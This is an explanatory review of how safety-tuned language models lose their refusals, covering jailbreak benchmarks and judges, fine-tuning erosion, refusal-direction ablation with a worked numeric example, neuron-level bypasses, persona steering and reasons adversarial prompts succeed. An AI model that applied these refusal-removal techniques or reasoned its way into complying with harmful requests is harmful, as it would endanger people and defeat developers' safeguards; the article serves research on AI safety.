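# How safety tuning in language models is lost: adversarial prompts, activation noise, further training and self-jailbreaking

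## Safety tuning, refusal and how failure is measured

Safety tuning trains a language model to refuse harmful requests. Developers apply it late in training, after the model has acquired most of its knowledge. Safety-tuned chatbots usually refuse dangerous requests, but the tuning can fail in several ways. A user can find a wording that gets an answer anyway. A customer can make the model refuse less by training it further, sometimes by accident. Someone with a copy of the model can edit it to remove the refusals, and a model that reasons before it answers can reason its way into complying. A jailbreak is any input or intervention that makes a safety-tuned model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

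### From predicting text to refusing

In pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through a language model and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behavior) until it is good at predicting what comes next. The resulting model can continue a recipe, a contract or a threatening letter, because the training text includes all of these. It has no settled habit of answering or declining questions.

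*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual two steps after pretraining: instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good responses, and preference optimisation, which makes the responses people prefer more likely. Safety tuning is the part of this training that deals with harmful requests, where the good response is some version of "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". The result is a chat model, which takes input in a fixed format with special markers that show where the user's words end and the reply should begin.

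Safety tuning teaches a model when to refuse without removing what it knows. A model trained on examples of declining to explain a poison, for instance, still knows the chemistry. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), a study of removing refusal from open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download and change), cites two papers that looked for evidence of this inside models. One found that preference optimisation left a model's capacity for toxic text in place and taught the model to bypass it. The other found that safety tuning made only a minimal change to the weights, which steers unsafe inputs to where those weights have almost no effect on them. Two papers don't settle the matter for every chat model, but they suggest that an attacker who gets past the refusal can still use the ability behind it.

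### Inside the model

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the process down in a convenient form. Call the vector for one token x. Each layer changes it twice, both times by addition:

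x becomes x + Attention(x and the vectors of all earlier tokens)

x becomes x + MLP(x)

Attention brings in information from earlier in the text. The MLP, a small network, works on each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts over. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At zero the model always picks the most likely token, but at higher values it can give different answers to the same question.

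A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed. Because each layer only adds to the stream, an outsider with the right access can also add to it or subtract from it. They do this using a direction, which is a vector r of length one in the same space as x. The product r · x (multiply the entries pairwise, then sum) measures how far x points along r, and (r · x) r is the part of x that lies along r. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 chat models depends heavily on one such direction, called the refusal direction.

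Each token a model writes becomes part of its input, so the first words of a reply influence the rest. Reasoning models use this effect by writing out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. The answer then builds on that text even if the reasoning is poor.

### Three kinds of access

Most people can only send prompts, either through an app or a programming interface. The provider controls everything else, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's words), any filters, and whether the account stays open. Users with only this access can still try adversarial wording or repeat the same request many times. Self-jailbreaking, in which a reasoning model reasons its way to complying with a harmful request, also requires no further access, and the user doesn't have to trick the model.

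Some providers also let customers train a copy of a closed model on their own examples, a process known as fine-tuning. The weights never leave the building, but the customer changes them all the same, and refusals can wear away even when the examples are harmless. The provider can push back, though. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on two ordinary instruction datasets, at $37.95 and $17.42 a run, and the model became *less* willing to fulfil harmful requests than it had been at the start. The same datasets had the opposite effect on two open-weight models. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during the training or afterwards, and they could not tell which. (Partway through, OpenAI also flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten questions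 in the safety test, and they had to drop those questions from some of the runs.)

Anyone who holds the weights can do all of this, and can also read the activations while the model runs, add vectors or random noise to them, or edit the weights to make the change permanent. They face no filter, and Arditi and colleagues point out that they can leave out the system prompt. A developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

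Results obtained with one kind of access to a model are weak evidence about attacks that use another. JailbreakBench, a public test set and leaderboard, labels each attack with the access it needs. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) excludes attacks on weights and through fine-tuning from its analysis because they need a different setup.

### What counts as a failure

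To measure failure, researchers send a model a list of harmful requests and have a judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, classify the responses. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share that receive a response judged harmful. The two rates add up to 100% only if every response that isn't a refusal is judged harmful.

A harmless example shows how measures of jailbreak success differ. A bakery trains a chat model never to reveal its sourdough recipe, which stands in for dangerous information, and a customer tries a jailbreak. The model could respond without refusing in three ways. It could give a history of bread, which leaves the customer without a recipe. It could list flour, water, salt and timings in numbered steps, but with ten times too much salt, which is a forbidden answer that makes inedible bread. Or it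 could give quantities that work, which is both forbidden and competent. A search for apologies counts all three replies as successful jailbreaks, while a judge that looks for forbidden content counts only the last two. Someone has to bake the bread to tell those two apart.

Scoring schemes differ in how much they measure beyond refusal. Xie and colleagues count a response as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that directly assists with the request, even when it opens with an apology. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) uses four classes: refusal, harmful compliance, non-harmful compliance and incoherent text. Fraser and colleagues show that a harmless reply can count as fulfilment. Their judge marked two models' replies to a request for political insults as "fulfilled", although one was a bland sentence about the economy and the other was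 a list of actual abuse. A separate toxicity scorer gave the first 0.04 out of 1 and the second 0.90. A further measure is the jailbreak tax, which is the accuracy a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), one of two test sets that appear often in this literature, contains 100 harmful requests in ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies. Each is paired with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, a request to plan a fake charity is paired with one to describe businesses that have misused donations. The harmless requests are needed because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score and be useless.

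Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, collected 313 requests in six categories that all the major providers they checked prohibit. They picked questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that checking a response is easy and publishing one gives little away. Their judge model reads each response and fills in a formula:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

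"Refused" is 1 or 0. The other two are ratings from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. Refusals and gibberish both score zero. This method comes much closer to measuring usefulness than a search for apologies does, but a convincing answer can still be wrong, and the salty sourdough example would probably score well.

Both lists are small. Souly and colleagues estimated a worst-case margin of error of about ±0.05 for 313 requests, at 90% confidence; the same calculation gives about ±0.08 for a list of 100. The lists also become outdated. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that newer models answer some JailbreakBench requests without a jailbreak, possibly because updated policies no longer forbid them. Xie and colleagues saw policy move in both directions. Meta's 70-billion-parameter model fulfilled 12% of their unsafe requests in Llama 2 and 35% in Llama 3, while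 Google's Gemini went from 33% to 7%. Such rates reflect what a developer chose to allow as well as what got past the safety training.

Measured success also depends on the number of tries. Many studies count a request as broken if *any* of K responses passes the judge. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p = 1%, where ninety tries raise the chance to about 60% although no single try is more effective. The paper also reports a test of Llama 2 on 50 harmful requests in their original wording, with no jailbreak. The model fulfilled none of them when asked once. When each request was repeated 100 times, a judge model labelled at least one response harmful for half of the requests. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that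 a model will keep refusing, and one paper's best-of-many figure doesn't measure the same thing as another's single-try figure. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another.

### How far to trust the judge

The simplest way to judge a response is to check it against a list of refusal phrases. A response that contains a listed phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", counts as a refusal, and any other response counts as a successful attack. The alternative is a judge model, a language model that reads the request and the response and decides whether the attack succeeded.

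Young gives their agreement with human labels as Cohen's kappa: 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for WildGuard (an open model built for this kind of moderation) and about 0.81 for fine-tuned judges. Kappa discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Xie and colleagues measured how well automated judges agree with human labels. Six of them labelled 7,040 responses as fulfilment or refusal, and half of those responses answered altered versions of the requests, such as translations and encodings. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement, keyword matching scored 37.3, WildGuard scored 60.6, and the five large models they fine-tuned as judges scored 80.8 to 83.8.

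The five fine-tuned judges had an advantage because they were trained on 2,640 of the benchmark's own labels and tested on the other 4,400. The judge from HarmBench, another safety benchmark, is also fine-tuned, but it scored only 0.525 on the same test, while GPT-4o scored 0.789 with no special training. So 0.81 is roughly what a judge can reach on the benchmark it was trained for, not what fine-tuned judges reach in general.

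Most other checks also find keyword matching less accurate than a model judge. Chao and colleagues compared judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 responses. The keyword rule matched the experts 56.0% of the time and wrongly flagged 64.2% of the harmless responses, while a judge built on Llama-3-70B matched them 90.7% of the time. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports 62% agreement for keywords and 92% for GPT-4 on 100 responses. Young, however, cites a comparison of six unmodified models in which keyword counts stayed within 5.5 points of a GPT-4 judge.

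Measuring attack success seems to become less reliable when jailbreaks produce unusual responses. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages for which models have seen little text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Keyword matching gave this attack a success rate of 96.0%, while a judge model that followed the StrongREJECT instructions gave it 2.7%. The researchers read the final responses from one of the three target models and found that 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English, which is plainly not a successful jailbreak. Nobody has validated this particular judge model against human labels, so 2.7% may also be inaccurate. No judge was always the strictest. For an attack that wraps requests in fiction, the StrongREJECT-style judge gave a success rate of 37.3%, while a third judge gave 0%.

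Two studies seem to contradict each other on how accurate judge models are. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts agreed with each other on 93% of 700 responses, and three judge models matched the experts on 89% to 97%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels and found that four well-known judges performed, on average, only slightly better than chance.

The difference probably lies in which responses the humans saw. *GuidedBench* drew its sample at random. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes the easy refusals, and then balanced harmful and harmless cases. By its counts, the labellers found harm in 1,437 of the 6,642, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, which looks like a swap, since it also reports that the counts fall as the harm ratings rise.) A judge can be accurate across all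 responses but poor on the ones that look harmful. An attack that generates thousands of responses and keeps whichever one the judge flags will select from that harder group. In one comparison in the paper, an attack of this kind had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's false alarms and the lowest after it.

A human audit in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found that WildGuard labels many refusals as compliance but few compliant responses as refusals, so attack success rates based on its labels may be too high. Judges also disagree with one another. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports kappas of 0.47 and 0.48 between some pairs, though the broad trends stayed much the same with every judge it used once it averaged over many responses. A large gap between two models, as measured by one judge, is therefore more reliable than the exact percentage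 for either model.

### Scores after further training

Further training makes safety measurements less steady, and Fraser and colleagues studied by how much. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Mistral, on two general-purpose datasets with all safety-related questions removed. They repeated every run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. Together with some runs on a model's own answers, this gave them 150 saved versions to test on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench.

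Fine-tuning on the two datasets raised the share of fulfilled requests every time, but the size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. In the most extreme case, the same Llama model, trained on the same data for the same length of time, fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Scores also varied when the same finished model was tested five times, generally more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. In response to the same hateful request, one model scolded the user on one try and produced racist remarks about foreign students on another. Raising the temperature made the Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges overlapped so much that a team with a single training run could have concluded the opposite.

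These models are small, and larger ones may vary less between seeds. But changing only the seed produced a nine-point gap here, and studies in this area usually run each experiment once because repeat runs are expensive. If a defence appears to cut harmful responses by five points in a single training run, the drop may be due to the seed rather than the defence.

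## Where refusal sits inside a model

Experiments on open-weight models mostly suggest that a small change can remove refusal, even though safety tuning adjusts billions of weights and could in principle spread refusal widely among them. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues proposed that a single direction in the residual stream controls refusal in each chat model, and most later researchers have either built on that claim or disputed it. The claim has held up fairly well as an account of how easily someone can switch refusal off, but it leaves out much of how a model comes to refuse.

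### The single-direction account

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. They recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the template tokens that sit between the end of the user's request and the start of the reply. For each layer and token position, they averaged the vectors for each set of requests and subtracted:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

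This produced many candidate vectors for each model. The researchers kept the one that did best on some further requests, which meant that removing it stopped refusals, adding it caused them, and the model otherwise behaved much as before. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, the refusal direction. Directional ablation removes the part of an activation x that lies along it:

x' = x − r̂(r̂·x)

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show what the formula does. Suppose the harmful requests average (4, 6) and the harmless ones average (1, 2). Then r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Now take a request whose activation is x = (5, 5). The product r̂·x is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and the part of x along r̂ is 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6). Subtracting it gives

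x' = (5, 5) − (4.2, 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

The result has no component along the refusal direction, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The same operation moves the harmful and harmless averages to the same point, (−0.32, 0.24), so they can no longer be told apart. Adding r to the harmless average, (1, 2), instead gives the harmful average, (4, 6).

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, they refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. With the direction r ablated at every layer and token, they refused far fewer and wrote harmful content. Adding r at one layer made them refuse harmless requests too. Asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Anyone with a model's weights can also edit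 them to make the effect of ablation permanent.

Ablation didn't work equally well everywhere. On a different set of harmful requests, the edited Llama 2 7B had an attack success rate of 79.9% with no system prompt but only 22.6% with its default one, which contains explicit safety guidelines. For Qwen 7B the system prompt made little difference (74.8% without it, 79.2% with it). So at least one model could still refuse a good deal without its refusal direction when the system prompt pushed it to. (The wording of the prompt may not be the whole reason. Further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggested that the two families also respond differently to system prompts in general.)

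Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof. They picked the direction using rules of thumb, and they say it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, or something with no simple name.

### What the subtraction picks up

The vector r contains every average difference between the two sets of prompts, including differences unrelated to refusal. If the harmful prompts are about hacking and the harmless ones are about cooking, part of r reflects the difference in topic. Replacing the cooking questions with harmless questions about hacking would cancel out that part.

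Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, tested directions from topic-matched prompts on a small Qwen model, using ten harmful requests that the original model refused. These directions never removed more than one of the ten refusals, at any layer or strength. Directions from the usual mixture of unrelated harmless prompts removed all ten at six layers. Petrov argues that the difference in topic supplies most of the length of r. Without it, r was about ten times shorter, and Petrov argues that removing such a small vector changes the activations too little to matter.

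This explanation is hard to reconcile with the ablation formula, which uses r̂, a vector that always has length one, so a short r gives just as strong an ablation as a long one. A short r might still point the wrong way, because chance differences between prompts would make up more of it. But in Petrov's comparison, one set of matched directions aligned with the difference between refused and answered prompts almost as well as the unmatched directions (60.2% against 68.9%).

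Ten requests and one 2-billion-parameter model are also limited evidence, and other researchers have used matched prompts without this trouble. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) extracts refusal directions from 269 sets of four closely matched prompts. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) paired 100 harmful prompts with closely matched harmless ones, and adding the resulting direction made a model refuse more. Neither result is a direct replication, since Kompella and Mahajan added a direction and Petrov removed one. Taking the three together, I think Petrov's failure is most likely specific to the model or the method.

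However, two vectors that are both called "refusal" can have quite different effects, depending on how they were derived. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, built a refusal vector from questions about whether to refuse, without using any harmful requests. Subtracting it from the activations of Llama 2 13B raised the rate at which the model answered harmful requests by only 7.7%, a much weaker effect than Arditi and colleagues found.

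### Many directions that do the same job

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation instead of subtraction to look for directions that control refusal, and found many. Adding any one of them makes the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it makes the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

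The directions form what the researchers call a concept cone. Take N directions b₁ to b_N, all at right angles to one another, and mix them in any proportions that are not negative:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). Wollschläger and colleagues claim that every direction inside the cone controls refusal by itself. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. They tested 256 random directions from each cone, and the worst of these were much less effective in cones with more dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, possibly because their activations have more entries and so more room for separate directions.

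Five perpendicular directions are not necessarily five separate mechanisms. Ablating one of two perpendicular directions leaves the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers mix them together. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a direction perpendicular to the one from the subtraction method, the subtraction direction also weakened in later layers. Ablating the subtraction direction likewise weakened the other one. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) found a similar effect with signals for particular categories of harm. The part of each category's signal that was perpendicular to the model's general harm signal could still cause refusals, and it could strengthen the general signal in later layers.

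Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter test, which they call representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one does not change how strongly the other appears in the activations at any layer. Several directions passed and still controlled refusal, although each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together raised the attack success rate, and with four or more it exceeded the rate for the subtraction direction. This is good evidence that refusal has more than one component, but it is limited because the researchers optimised all the directions towards the same example responses, which they had generated with the subtraction direction. They acknowledge that the shared targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

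Models also refuse for reasons other than danger, such as when a question lacks necessary details or asks what they had for breakfast. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including hate speech, help with crime, unqualified professional advice, incomplete requests and mistaken refusals of harmless requests. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Typical values in Gemma 2 9B were 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to 0.

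Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on refusal rates. As the researchers increased the strength, the model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, along much the same curve. The wording varied with the direction added. One led the model to cite a policy, and another led it to ask for missing information.

Ablation separated the directions better. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the four categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusal broadly. Joad and colleagues then analyzed the activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that describe each activation using only a few of a large set of learned features. Many kinds of refusal shared a core set of features, while other features were specific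 to one kind. That would explain how a single vector can control refusal in general even though the kinds of refusal differ.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their direction represents refusal or harm. In a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, harm and refusal nearly always occur together, so a simple subtraction cannot separate them. The informative cases are harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

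Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used these mistakes to compare activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few tokens later, after the template's closing markers. When the model answered a harmful request, the activations at the end of the request still resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they resembled those for requests that the model accepts. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. So the activations at the end of the request reflect whether it is harmful, and those at the end of the prompt reflect whether the model will refuse it.

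Zhao and colleagues then computed a harm direction from the end of the request. They report that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so they could not use refusal rates to distinguish the two. Instead, they followed each request with a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not.

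When asked whether making a cake could cause harm, the model normally replies "No". Adding the harm direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". From this result alone, the refusal direction may simply have had no effect. But when the question was about making a bomb, adding it changed the reply from "Certainly" to "No", which taken literally means that making a bomb could not cause harm. The refusal direction seems to push the model towards negative words whatever the question is. In an online discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues agreed with a commenter that saying "No" is different from declining to answer, and suggested that the direction acts shallowly by eliciting refusal tokens.

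Later studies support the separation. *HARC* (2026) found that the similarity between the harm and refusal directions changes with depth, and reported this kind of structure in five model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions differ most in the late layers. Kompella and Mahajan studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages that refuses less reliably outside English. The model's harm direction was nearly the same in every language they tested, with a cosine of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages in the middle layers. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was almost perpendicular to this direction at every layer, and it was largest near the end of the network. The difference in refusal between languages therefore seems to arise after the model has recognized the harm.

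If a model represents a request as harmful even when it fails to refuse it, a detector could read that signal directly. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, called Latent Guard. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, it identified 75% of the harmful prompts given to Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. But these were all jailbreaks that had worked, so Qwen2 had refused none of them. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) made a fairer comparison across 15 models, counting a refusal as a detection and allowing both methods the same rate of false alarms on harmless prompts. The internal monitors did no better than the models' own refusals.

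### How much of a model's moral knowledge refusal uses

Language models can judge more than harm, such as whether a lie was justified or a promise was worth breaking, and refusal might draw on all of these judgments. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested this on four open-weight models: OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

OLMo's developers have published versions of the model from throughout its training, so researchers can trace when its internal directions formed. Reblitz-Richardson found three directions that together capture much of the difference between moral and neutral text. These formed early in pretraining, rotated by about 40 degrees during instruction tuning, and hardly moved after that. The refusal direction formed mostly after pretraining. Its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model had a cosine similarity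 of only 0.155 with the final direction, but this is above the roughly 0.07 that a matched comparison could produce by chance, so pretraining left a faint precursor. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory report, is consistent with this. Harm directions from late pretraining had a modest effect on the finished chat model, much smaller than that of directions from later training stages.

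In the main experiment, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between matched requests to see which parts changed the outcome. The swap began with the harm direction alone and widened to all three moral directions. As it widened, its effect on the model's moral judgements grew. Its effect on refusals was no larger with all three directions than with the harm direction alone, and about three-quarters of what drove refusals lay outside the moral directions. Ablating the refusal direction cut OLMo's refusal rate from 25% to zero but barely affected its moral judgements (0.73 versus 0.75).

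This would explain why refusal is so easy to remove without damaging a model's grasp of right and wrong, at least in OLMo. The full experiment covered only that model, with 42 pairs of requests. A lighter version on the other three gave mixed results:

| Model | What its refusals appear to depend on |
|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Harm, and little else from the moral directions |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Broad moral content |
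| Qwen2.5-7B | More than harm alone, but the sample was too small to say what |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Harm, although the model's written reasoning can argue it into or out of refusing |

A low cosine between two directions does not show that a model ignores one when it produces the other. Llama is a counterexample, since its refusal direction is also nearly perpendicular to its direction for moral judgement (a cosine of 0.08). Reblitz-Richardson adds that the last token before the reply carries only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions of information in these models, which makes it hard for moral content to show up there.

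### Personas and the late layers

Something can also interfere after a model registers harm and before it writes a refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a direction for a compliant persona by contrasting instructions to be compliant with instructions to be the opposite. Adding it to Llama 3.1 8B cut refusals on the 313 StrongREJECT requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. The cosine between the persona and refusal directions was −0.18, so the persona direction was not just the refusal direction reversed, which would give −1.

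The effect was less dangerous than the drop in refusals suggests. The steered Llama produced broken or incoherent text in 56.2% of cases, and its StrongREJECT score was only 7.0%. Qwen2.5-7B's refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%, but this result is harder to interpret because about a quarter of its responses counted as broken even before steering.

Zhong and Li argue that the persona acts in late layers, where it affects whether the model expresses a refusal that earlier layers have already prepared. Adding the refusal direction back at an early layer did almost nothing for Llama's refusals, while adding it at two late layers brought them up to 65.5%. Removing the persona direction two layers after the layer where it was added restored refusals to 85.9%, compared with 1.6% when they removed a random direction there. Zhong and Li emphasize a higher figure, 96.8%, but they got it by removing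 the persona direction at the same layer where they had added it, which mostly undoes the original change. The later removal is a better test, and it supports a late effect in this one model, though it doesn't explain how the persona produces it.

Refusal also depends on how the model represents the user. Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B harmful requests in disguised wording, and it answered 39% of them. When they shifted its activations away from representing the user as selfish, it answered 52%. They also generated text directly from the activations of earlier layers, skipping the later ones, and often recovered harmful content that the full model would have withheld. As in the Llama and Sarvam experiments, refusal seems to arise in the later layers.

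### Refusal in the first few tokens

Refusal can be located by position in the response as well as by layer. In 2024 Qi and colleagues described "shallow safety alignment", in which safety tuning acts mostly on the first few tokens of a response. A reply that opens with "I'm sorry" will probably continue as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure" will probably continue as an answer. If tuning has changed little beyond the opening, a model that starts to comply has learned little that would return it to refusing.

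Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, measured how much the first token gives away. They took the average score that a model gives to typical refusal openings as its first token, and subtracted the average score of typical compliant ones:

F = average score of refusal openings − average score of compliant openings

A positive F predicts a refusal. The prediction was right for 94% to 100% of harmful prompts in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. This result is expected under shallow alignment but doesn't prove it, because the first word would also indicate whether the model will refuse if that had been thoroughly worked out before any text was generated.

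In reasoning models, the first tokens belong to the chain of thought and may contain no decision about whether to refuse. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction to Sarvam-30B during a single step, the effect faded within about two layers. When they added it for every token the model wrote, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and 4% of the harmless ones. Refusal in this model seems to build up over the whole text. The second model they studied doesn't write out its reasoning, so they could not check whether the same is true of other reasoning models.

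### Down to the neurons

A neuron here is one unit of an MLP. It outputs a single number, which scales a fixed vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. If refusal depends on a direction, some neurons must help write that direction, and two studies in 2026 looked for them.

Liu and colleagues identified 50 of the 350,208 neurons in Qwen3-4B that, when switched off, changed the form of the model's response to 80% of 520 harmful prompts. The model complied harmfully in only three cases, all with disclaimers. Most often, instead of using the stock phrase about being unable to assist, it warned that the request was illegal and unethical, then discussed the consequences. The neurons control how the model refuses more than whether it refuses. The model still gave these warnings when the researchers switched off 500 neurons, which they take as a sign that this behaviour comes from pretraining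 and is located elsewhere in the network.

A smaller test in the paper appears to contradict this, because switching off the same 50 neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into "compliance". But that test covered only the first 60 tokens of each response and reused the prompts used to find the neurons. It probably counted the warnings as compliance, since the larger test found almost no real compliance.

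Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks research group that publicised the work, describes the result more strongly than the paper does. Its summary calls refusal a thin layer that an attacker with access to a model's internals could disable, and leaves out the finding of three harmful responses in 520. Palo Alto Networks sells the external filters that the summary recommends. The effect also varied between model families. In Gemma, switching off the neurons that the method picked out did not change the score F.

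Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, report finding individual neurons that control refusal itself in seven Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models, with an average attack success rate of 91.7% on JailbreakBench. Both studies include Qwen3-4B, so a difference between models cannot explain why one found almost no harmful compliance and the other a great deal. They used different methods to choose and change neurons, and both results may be correct. In that case, the 50 neurons would control a common way of phrasing refusals, and we could infer little about what other neurons can do from the failure to break safety by switching these off.

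## Why adversarial prompts get past refusal

A prompt determines a model's activations, so the right wording can weaken refusal even when the user cannot subtract a direction from those activations directly. Researchers first explained this by looking at how developers train models, and later by comparing activations with and without a jailbreak.

### Two causes proposed in 2023

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes, one of which is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. In the bakery example, the customer could add harmless-looking rules about the reply's wording that an ordinary refusal would break. The model has been trained extensively to follow such rules. If it follows them, its reply opens in a way that rarely leads to a refusal,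 and because safety tuning acts mostly on the first few tokens, the model then tends to complete the answer.

The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety tuning does. The customer could ask for the recipe in a code or an odd format that the model learned to read during pretraining but that none of its refusal examples used. The model can then interpret the request, but its safety tuning hasn't trained it to refuse requests in that form.

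Wei and colleagues tested 30 prompting methods, including a control that left the request unchanged, on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two of the strongest models of the time. Their main set of 32 harmful requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own efforts to find failures, so safety tuning should have handled them well. The researchers labelled the replies by hand, and an answer counted if it was on topic, even if it was inaccurate. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered one request and Claude none. With the best single attack for each model, GPT-4 answered 94% of the requests and Claude 84%, and every request was answered under at least one attack. On 317 further requests that both models normally refused, at least one of three leading attacks worked 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

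Two controls support the idea of competing objectives. GPT-4 answered seven of the 32 requests when an attack dictated how its reply should open, but two when a neutral greeting replaced that opening. It answered eight when another attack restricted how it could phrase its reply, and none when the restrictions were reversed. The specific conflict therefore seems to matter, not just the extra text. But the numbers are small, and the first attack never worked on Claude.

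The best evidence for mismatched generalisation is that GPT-4's greater ability made it easier to attack with encoded requests. GPT-4 answered 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, answered 3% and gave unclear replies to 91% because it couldn't read the encoding.

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve either problem. They pointed to the training objective of InstructGPT, a model on which OpenAI based GPT-4. In simplified form, training maximises

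reward − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (skill at predicting ordinary text)

The reward reflects human preferences, and the other two terms, weighted by β and γ, keep the model close to its earlier behaviour even while developers train it to be safe. A bigger model trained in the same way has the same trade-off. It also understands more kinds of input, all of which safety tuning would have to cover. Training against particular attacks gives only limited protection. Claude refused every role-play attack, and even a harmless request presented in the same way, but other methods still worked on it.

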